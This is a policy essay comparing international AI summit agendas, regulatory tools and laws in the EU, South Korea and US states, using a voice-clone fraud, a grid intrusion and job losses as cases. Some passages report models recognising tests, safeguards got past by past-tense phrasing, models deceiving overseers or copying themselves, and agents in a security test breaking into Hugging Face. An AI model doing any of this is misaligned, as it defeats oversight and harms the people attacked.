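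There is less data on grants. On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms from AI. The Ford and MacArthur foundations also made major grants that year to organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. At least some funders kept supporting work on current harms after the extinction warnings that spring. But grants take months to arrange, so late 2023 was too early to see a slow shift, and current harms could have received a smaller share of funding even if the total for them rose.

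### What reached the statute book and the agenda

The claim about laws matters most to a legislature but has the weakest evidence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee counted cyberattacks and disinformation among those issues, and it didn't rule out catastrophe.

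Governments kept working on present harms while extinction was in the headlines. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as the safety of advanced models. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act weeks after the order. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. These examples rule out the simplest version of the claim, that governments can attend to only one kind of harm at a time. They don't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

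Many of the same governments produced three statements at international summits in 15 months, which allows a closer look at their agendas. The first, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" but said that existing forums should deal with them. The work programme that followed covered only "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems that could be as dangerous. At the summit itself, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

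The organisers had a reasonable explanation for what looks like distraction. They thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and job losses. A city can repair its own welfare algorithm but has no power over a model that a company trains abroad. The explanation holds only if somebody deals with these harms at home, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible.

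In May 2024, the agenda broadened and became more specific about severe risks. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. A companion statement by ministers listed dangers including models that help people make biological weapons and models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. Companies including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI also promised to adopt safety frameworks for their most advanced systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes this promise as the meeting's most significant result.

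The version of the February 2025 Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada has no thresholds and doesn't mention frontier models or catastrophe. It commends the two earlier summits and notes their voluntary commitments. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised "a shift from science fiction to reality".

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
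| Present harms | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Privacy, accountability | Risks to information integrity; nothing on bias or privacy |
| Slow social effects | Little beyond the digital divide | Retraining, energy use, digital divides | New networks to study jobs and energy use |
| Severe future risks | The whole work programme | Weapons, escape from oversight, thresholds | A reference to earlier commitments |
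| Growth and access | General support | Two of the three goals | Much of the programme |

Severe risks nearly disappeared from the Paris statement, but present harms did not clearly benefit, as they should have if the two were competing for the same space. Bias and privacy disappeared too, and although slow social effects got more attention, so did economic growth and wider access to AI. This supports the reverse distraction claim only in part, and only if "long-term" means extinction and "present" includes employment.

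*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives and politicians talk, attributes the change to commercial pressure and competition between countries. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. An analysis of language is more reliable for showing when such a change happened than why, but this explanation fits the texts better than the idea that attention to one kind of harm took it from the other.

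A summit can also cover both kinds of harm. The Paris summit had five workstreams, including one on trust, safety and security, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends keeping advanced AI as the series' core subject, or at least giving it a core track while the host country pursues its own interests in another. A separate track keeps a subject from losing all its time to a more fashionable one.

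All these summit texts are voluntary, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points out. They show what governments were willing to say together, which can differ a good deal from what their parliaments were doing at the time.

### Applying the evidence to India

Nearly all the evidence on public opinion comes from the United States, though one experiment included 1,500 Britons. Indians may have heard less about the risk of extinction from AI, or have different experiences of fraud, surveillance and work, so the same headlines may affect them differently. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the prospects of the global South well.

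The balance was different in the news study's Indian articles. Deliberate misuse was the most common subject, in 34.5% of them, followed by social, economic and environmental harms in 28.9%. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 15.5%, the lowest share of the six countries. Allaham and colleagues used only free online articles in English, so they missed Indian coverage in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

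India's record at the summits is also mixed. It joined the Bletchley Declaration, and at Seoul its ministers signed the detailed statement on severe risks, but its leader did not sign the shorter declaration. India then co-chaired the Paris summit, signed the statement there, and hosted the next summit in Delhi. Signing these texts doesn't show whether the government is giving serious attention to every kind of harm or to none of them.

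The size of the state's technical staff could matter more than public opinion. If one small team has to both write the rules on deepfakes and test powerful models, spending more time on one task leaves less for the other. Countries that can afford two teams can avoid this trade-off. Records of how officials divide their working hours would be better evidence of it than any survey, and parliamentary questions could show whether members' interest in one kind of harm falls when their interest in another rises.

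## Which rules work against both kinds of harm

A government with one small technical team would like rules that work against several kinds of harm at once. The seven candidates are incident reporting, testing before release, outside audits, transparency by developers, liability, content labels and compute thresholds. They are easier to judge against particular cases than in general.

*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a fraudster who called a 67-year-old man in Kolkata, sounding exactly like one of his acquaintances. The caller said that a relative was in hospital and urgently needed money, and the man transferred Rs 95,990 in less than an hour. India has no official count of voice-clone frauds, but the government recorded 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints of all kinds in 2025, with losses of about Rs 225 billion.

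The other case, at an electricity company, is invented, but it goes only slightly further than recent events. In August 2026 US agencies warned of an "active threat" to industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and other machinery in the energy and water industries. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that hackers were disguising AI-generated attack scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies described scouting and preparation, not a break-in at a power company. In October, Sabin (2026) reported new research on the same danger in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. In the invented case, hackers use scripts from an open model running on their own computers to get into an Indian electricity company's controllers, and an engineer locks them out before anyone loses power.

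### Sorting harms by cause

One of these cases is a small theft and the other could have blacked out a city, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put both kinds of event in the same category. Governments at the Bletchley summit started this series of reports. More than 100 experts worked on the latest edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international bodies, including India, nominated advisers. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

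- Malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm. This covers scams and sexual deepfakes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in ways nobody intended. This covers both unreliable answers and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. This covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

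This classification groups harms by cause rather than by when they occur, so scam calls fall in the same category as biological weapons, and invented facts in the same category as a machine that nobody can stop. Grouping by cause helps in choosing rules, because a rule usually works by interrupting a cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, the Hugging Face break-in was a malfunction that took the form of a cyberattack.

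The document covers less than its title suggests. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore doesn't cover a simple algorithm that wrongly stops someone's welfare payments. Bengio and colleagues intend their work to complement broader assessments, such as the one by the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel's first findings cover seven areas, including human rights, the economy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

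The 2026 edition also includes no evidence from December 2025 or later. It describes no AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish without human help, but OpenAI's agents carried one out in July.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It calls the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma". Governments still have to decide how much risk to accept, which risks to deal with first and who should pay. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and the report found no established way for anyone to check that decision before a model is released.

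### Incident reporting

An incident-reporting system collects reports of harm and near misses so that somebody can find patterns and warn others. Aviation is the usual model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA, the US space agency, collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. In most industries, the legal duty to report falls on businesses, while members of the public may report voluntarily.

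A duty on AI companies would do little for the man in Kolkata. He doesn't know which program copied Ajoy's voice, and the company that made it probably never heard about the fraud. Victims may also stay silent out of embarrassment. But an ordinary call to 1930, India's cyber-fraud helpline, could help him, because officials can sometimes stop a transfer if they hear about it quickly. According to Seth, the government's fraud-reporting system had helped save more than Rs 111 billion across about 3.3 million complaints by the end of June 2026, or about Rs 34,000 per complaint.

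Speed matters less for finding patterns than for recovering money. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A report after 15 days could reveal that a gang is using the same script on many families, but it would come too late to recover the money.

Reporting could help more at the electricity company. If it told a national agency about the intrusion that day, other companies with the same controllers could check their own systems that evening. But nobody lost power, so it is unclear whether the intrusion would count as an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that laws and databases differ on whether a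 near miss is an incident. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no AI rule in its sample that imposes a binding duty to report a near miss.

A broader definition would only partly fix this. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would count near misses, but it leaves the question of how such a system would apply to open models for later research. It suggests that whoever hosts the model might report incidents. In the electricity case, the hackers host the model themselves, so the electricity company has to be the one required to report.

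Someone must then read the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk. Some financial regulators also require firms to review their incidents together for common causes. A bank that did this might discover that 40 separate frauds used the same voice service.

### Testing, audits and transparency

Testing usually starts when a developer is preparing to release a model. The developer runs the tests or gives outside testers access, then decides whether to add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. Evidence suggests that testing can change what companies do. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

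One laboratory could test for both cases, but it would run different tests on different products. For the fraud, testers would check whether a voice service lets a customer copy the voice of someone who hasn't agreed to it. For the intrusion, they would check whether a general-purpose model can write a working attack on an industrial controller. A law that required testing only of frontier models would not cover the voice service.

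Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that users have got past safeguards simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

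$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

or about 63% for 100 attempts. A fraudster can retry too, but a safeguard that slows down every fraudster will still reduce the number of victims. A saboteur may need to succeed only once.

Auditors check whether a system works as its owner says and whether the company follows its own rules and the law. They can start on a fixed date or when a regulator orders it, and the company has to open its records. In the Kolkata case, they might examine how the bank handles an unusually large transfer by an elderly customer. At the electricity company, they might look for controllers that anyone can reach over the internet, the kind the hackers in the American warning were searching for. Neither audit requires much knowledge of AI. An audit of the model's developer would be less useful in both cases, because a scammer can choose a service that no one has audited and the hackers were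 running a copy of the model on their own machines.

Transparency rules require developers to disclose details such as their training data, test results and safeguards, usually when they release a model. This helps outsiders judge a company's claims. Knowing the training data is particularly useful, because researchers have found that removing dangerous material from it can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills. But companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and protecting their work from competitors.

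The man in Kolkata would not have read a technical document about a voice model before answering his phone. But an electricity company's security staff might well read that a new model is good at attacking controllers, and hurry to update theirs. Hackers could read it too, so it may be better to give the details to defenders before publishing them.

### Liability

A liability claim follows a loss, and the injured person usually has to bring it. The man in Kolkata would need to find the caller, or show that the bank or the maker of the voice tool had failed in some duty. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can handle general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and many parties share responsibility, from the model's developer to its user.

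This reduces both the victim's chance of compensation and the incentive to prevent fraud. If victims win damages from the tool's maker in one case out of 50, a fraud of Rs 95,990 costs the company Rs 1,920 on average. The company would therefore lose money on a safeguard that cost Rs 5,000 for each fraud it prevented, even though society would benefit by far more than that. Making it easier to sue would strengthen the incentive to prevent fraud. So would requiring banks to refund victims without proof of fault, although the banks would then have the incentive.

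Because the engineer stopped the intrusion, there is little to sue over beyond the cost of cleaning up. If the hackers had caused a long blackout, customers might have had claims against the electricity company, and the risk of such claims gives the company a reason to maintain its defences.

Liability can also discourage reporting, since a company that admits to a near miss may be giving evidence to someone who later sues it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal that AI regulation separate reporting from liability, as aviation does, and use independent investigators. India's proposed incident database would also keep reports separate from penalties. The law can encourage reporting and preserve liability if it protects reports of near misses but still lets injured people obtain the facts they need for a claim.

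### Labels and watermarks

Labelling rules apply when someone creates or publishes synthetic content. The maker of the tool embeds a watermark, which is a signal in the file, or a platform shows users a notice. The evidence for these notices is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to only 21.6%. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

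A good labelling rule would probably not have protected the man in Kolkata. He was listening to a phone call, with no on-screen notice to warn him. A criminal can also pick a tool that adds no watermark, or remove the watermark afterwards. Seth's advice to hang up and call back on a saved number is more practical. Labels make more sense for videos on large platforms, where a company can check files before millions of people see them.

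Labels would not stop a malicious script at the electricity company, because a controller runs the script the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. Labels would matter there only if the hackers had first used a deepfake to trick an employee into giving them a password.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines which models other rules apply to. If training a model takes more than a set number of basic calculations, such as $10^{26}$, its developer has to notify the government, test the model or report on its safety. Compute thresholds are appealing because developers can estimate the total before training ends, and few companies can afford to reach the threshold.

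The cloned voice almost certainly came from a model far below any such figure. The threshold might apply to the model behind the intrusion, but less reliably each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If $C_0$ is the amount needed today and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ a year, the amount needed after $t$ years is

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

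With efficiency tripling each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ calculations today would need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, well under the threshold, with no loss of ability.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes further gaps. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original computation. A model can also become more capable by using more computation on each answer, which doesn't count towards training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping the limit at $10^{26}$ for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models trained to benefit from long computation when they are used. The lower limit would cover many more developers.

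The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls fixed computation thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses computation more modestly, as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. This is reasonable despite Hooker's criticism if regulators can also review a smaller model when they have other evidence that it is dangerous.

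### When nothing has gone wrong

As an example of the decline in junior programming jobs, suppose that a software company in Bengaluru hired 100 graduates in 2024 and, because of AI, only 60 in 2026. The company dismissed nobody, and the AI worked as its developer intended. The 40 other graduates who might have been hired don't know that AI affected them.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening, though not everywhere. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect of AI on total employment. Other studies they cite found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older ones. A British study found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts.

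Most of the seven tools would not help here, because there is no incident to report or defect to find, and no court would award damages to graduates when a company lawfully hired fewer of them. A test can show that a model is good at routine programming, but that gives customers a reason to buy it. Disclosure comes closest to helping, if employers as well as developers have to do it. If large firms reported how they use AI and how many beginners they hire, a labour ministry could see hiring change while students were still choosing their courses.

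Bengio and colleagues concede that layers of safeguards may do less against systemic risks than against misuse and accidents. The remedies for systemic risks lie mostly in labour and education policy, and their effects are uncertain too. Governments often propose retraining, for example, but studies of it have had mixed results.

The table gives a judgement of how much each tool would do in the three cases.

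| Tool | Who acts, and when | Kolkata fraud | Electricity intrusion | Fewer entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies or victims, after harm or a near miss | Useful if officials can stop the transfer | Very useful if near misses count | No incident |
| Testing before release | Developers, sometimes with outside testers | Some use; criminals can switch tools | Some use; attackers can keep trying | Hints at which tasks AI will take over |
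| Outside audits | Independent reviewers, on a schedule or by order | Useful at the bank | Very useful at the electricity company | No defect |
| Developer transparency | Developers, at release | Little use | Some use to defenders, and to attackers | Little use without data from employers |
| Liability | Injured people, after a loss | Weak for one small loss | Weak for a near miss | No breach of duty |
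| Content labels | Toolmakers and platforms, when content appears | Little use on a phone call | None | None |
| Compute thresholds | Developers, when training passes the limit | None | Some use, for the largest models | None |

Reporting and audits work against both short-term and long-term harms, and testing partly does. But most of the benefit of reporting and audits comes from applying them to companies that use AI, such as banks and electricity companies. A single AI law that placed duties only on developers would lose much of that benefit.

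### Open models

Some rules that would reduce one harm would make another worse, and restrictions on open models are the hardest example. A team in India could adapt an open model to a language that the large companies have neglected, or use one to study how cloned voices differ from real ones, without paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train its own. But the hackers in the electricity case can also strip out an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model once people have copied it.

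One proposed compromise is to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. This prevents a government from banning a model that gives criminals nothing new. But small increases add up. If ten releases each raise the risk by 2%, the total risk rises by about 22%, even though each release looked harmless on its own.

Developers can also release a model in stages, or remove dangerous material from the data before training. One study found that filtering the training data prevented harmful modification ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it might also remove useful knowledge. Filtering suits some dangers better than others, because few people need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more deadly, while the engineers who protect a power station need much of the same knowledge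 as an attacker.

### Monitoring and privacy

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for customers who try to clone a stranger's voice or attack a controller, and can close their accounts. To do this, it has to examine what people type, including medical questions and business secrets. Logging everything a model produces would also help investigators identify synthetic content later, but it would create a large store of private material that someone could steal or a government could demand.

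A user who runs an open model at home sends no data to anyone, so a rule that pushed people towards monitored services would reduce their privacy. Monitoring can also hinder security work. Staff at an electricity company may ask a model how to break into the company's controllers so that they can fix the weakness first, and a filter can't easily tell them from hackers. Checking customers' identities would partly solve this problem, but it requires users to give up more personal information.

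Legislators can limit the damage by restricting how long companies keep logs and requiring a court order before the police can see them. But if companies delete logs sooner, they might have no record of an intrusion that took a year to discover.

### Limited staff and money

The three cases also need different workers. If an analyst can read 20 fraud complaints a day for 250 days a year, reading all 2.8 million complaints from 2025 in a year would take about 560 analysts, so an agency would have to rely on samples or software to find the ones that involve AI. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities might take only a dozen people, but they would be specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Neither group would help much in finding out why a company in Bengaluru hired fewer graduates.

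A country can save money by using foreign test results for a model sold worldwide, but India still needs local officials who can act within the hour to stop a payment from a bank in Kolkata.

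## How legislatures outside India have divided the two

The European Union has a single law, the AI Act, but roughly divides the work of enforcing it. An office in Brussels supervises the companies that build the most powerful models, while authorities in each member state supervise most of the firms and public bodies that use AI to hire people or assess loans. American states have passed separate laws for the two kinds of harm, and the United Kingdom has debated both without passing a general AI law.

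Lawmakers have often changed AI laws after passing them. Between March and July 2026, they rewrote the AI Act, Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms and New York's law on advanced models, in each case before some of the law's duties had taken effect.

### Three tracks in one European law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans companies from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, with narrow exceptions, and from building facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. These bans deal with present harms and have applied since February 2025.

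A second track covers high-risk uses, which are legal if the supplier manages risks, checks its data for bias, keeps records and lets a person oversee the system. The Act classifies these systems by their purpose, so software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets welfare is generally high-risk, however little computation went into it. But the Act doesn't count a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so it doesn't cover some of the software that wrongly cuts off welfare payments.

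Whether a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" depends on what it can do. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to the current official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* (2026). The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

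The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include damage to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to comply with the Act, lists four specific risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of the four are standard examples of severe future risks.

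Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities enforce most of the rest. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for most other breaches.

### A late addition

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no separate rules for powerful models. It sorted AI by use, which left no obvious place for a model with many uses, such as writing emails and computer programs. In December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, national governments added provisions on general-purpose systems that they had been working on for months. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of all "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

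In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, and France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The dispute threatened the whole Act, including the parts on hiring and welfare, which were not then in dispute. Negotiators settled it in December by creating two levels of duties. Developers of most general-purpose models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, and only developers of the most capable models also have safety duties.

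The extinction warnings of that spring may have helped the safety duties survive, but there was also a commercial argument for them. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect that model's training data, so a law that put every duty on the small company would make it vouch for data it couldn't see. Small firms therefore had a reason to want duties on the largest developers even if they didn't take loss of control seriously.

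### What the 2026 amendments delayed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and they became law the following month as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They took about eight months from proposal to signature, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

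The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, contains most of the dates below.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| The bans agreed in 2024 | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other enforcement powers for those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content, for tools already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
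| Ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes or child-abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The longest delay, 16 months, affects the people whom automated decisions already harm. Lawmakers justified it by pointing out that the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late, so companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had finished explaining. This is a fair reason for a delay, though the standards were late partly because European institutions had set themselves a timetable they couldn't meet.

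The delay will last longer for some products than the table shows. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design, which may happen soon for most software.

The amendments also weakened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. A component now counts as a safety component only if its supplier intends it to prevent danger to people or property, so fewer qualify. AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machines, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028.

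But some protections against present harms became stronger. The new ban covers "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic sexual image, and took effect within five months of the signature. It also applies to a general image generator if people can predictably and repeatedly get such images from it and its supplier hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Users break the ban only if they make the images on purpose.

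Another change lets more companies process sensitive personal data to look for bias. A bank can't easily find out whether its software treats ethnic minorities differently unless it knows applicants' ethnicity. Lawmakers accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of fairness, but allowed this processing only where strictly necessary.

Meanwhile, the dates for the duties on the most powerful models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards, fine its developer or have the model withdrawn. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use formal powers where those aren't enough. The office may not have the staff to do much more than that. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected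 staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The amendments extend the AI Office's supervision to many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, the office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a model developer's own chatbot produces sexual deepfakes, the case will probably go to the same office that handles loss-of-control risks. Which European regulator handles a case therefore depends partly on who built the system, as well as on the harm it causes.

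### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's National Assembly also addressed both kinds of harm in one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act contains no bans, but it requires operators of "high-impact" AI to manage risks, protect users and keep a person in charge. This category includes systems used in hiring, loan screening, healthcare and nuclear power. Suppliers of generative AI must label its output.

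South Korea places a separate safety duty on developers of AI systems that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train and meet some further conditions. These developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to respond to accidents. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so the developer of a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would normally have safety duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

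South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT both enforces the Act and promotes the AI industry. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine in the EU would be $600 million, or 30,000 times as much. South Korea has a single framework in the full sense, with one act and one lead ministry, but the fine for ignoring it would be negligible for a large company.

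### Colorado drops a duty to prevent discrimination

Congress has passed no general AI statute, only narrow laws such as one in 2025 that requires platforms to take down sexual deepfakes, so most American AI legislation has come from the states. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law, since repealed and replaced, would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the effects of their systems and run risk-management programmes, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

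Those duties never took effect. Legislators first moved the start from February to June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while it heard a challenge to the law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later senators introduced a replacement. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

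The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. Its definition of software includes almost any computation on personal data, so the law can apply to the simple rule-following programs that the European law leaves out.

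Suppose an employer in Denver uses software to score 1,000 applicants, and the software marks down graduates of certain colleges where most students are Hispanic. Under the 2024 law, the employer and the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent this. Under the new law, the employer has to tell applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days, send each rejected applicant a plain description of the software's role in the decision. Rejected applicants can correct false information and ask a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". But each applicant learns only about their own result, and the law doesn't require anyone to compare results across applicants.

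*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the electronic-privacy group EPIC, lists what Colorado removed, including risk management and the duty of care. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and a company can't defend itself by blaming the software. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the new law drops the old one's exemption for small businesses that use these systems.

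Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can act on breaches of the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 100 working days a year, to oversee all the employers, lenders, landlords and insurers in the state that the law covers.

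### California and New York regulate catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, instead addresses catastrophic risks from models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model does something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and thereby kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition would exclude a hospital algorithm that killed 500 patients one at a time.

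California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. They don't need permission to release a model. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it targeted the most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection resembles the argument for putting present harms first, though many of the companies that would have had to comply are based in his state.

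New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it, and that she wrote that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

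The amendments also changed which developers have the heaviest duties. The original law applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses the $500 million revenue test described in the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train a model as dangerous as any other company's and have only the lighter duties.

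New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless there is an immediate danger to life. New York's Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, can write and enforce further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after California's law took effect, shows how narrow the definitions are. The law makes loss of control of a model reportable if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The agents that broke in were in a security test, though not one in which they were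 supposed to attack a real company. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident was reportable, and this ambiguity makes the law a poor basis for an early-warning system.

### Washington acts without a statute

The federal government has meanwhile tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), although no such standard existed.

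Six months later the same administration was itself restricting frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 addressed the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models and called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and argues that the president couldn't have required licensing without statutory authority or a new law from Congress.

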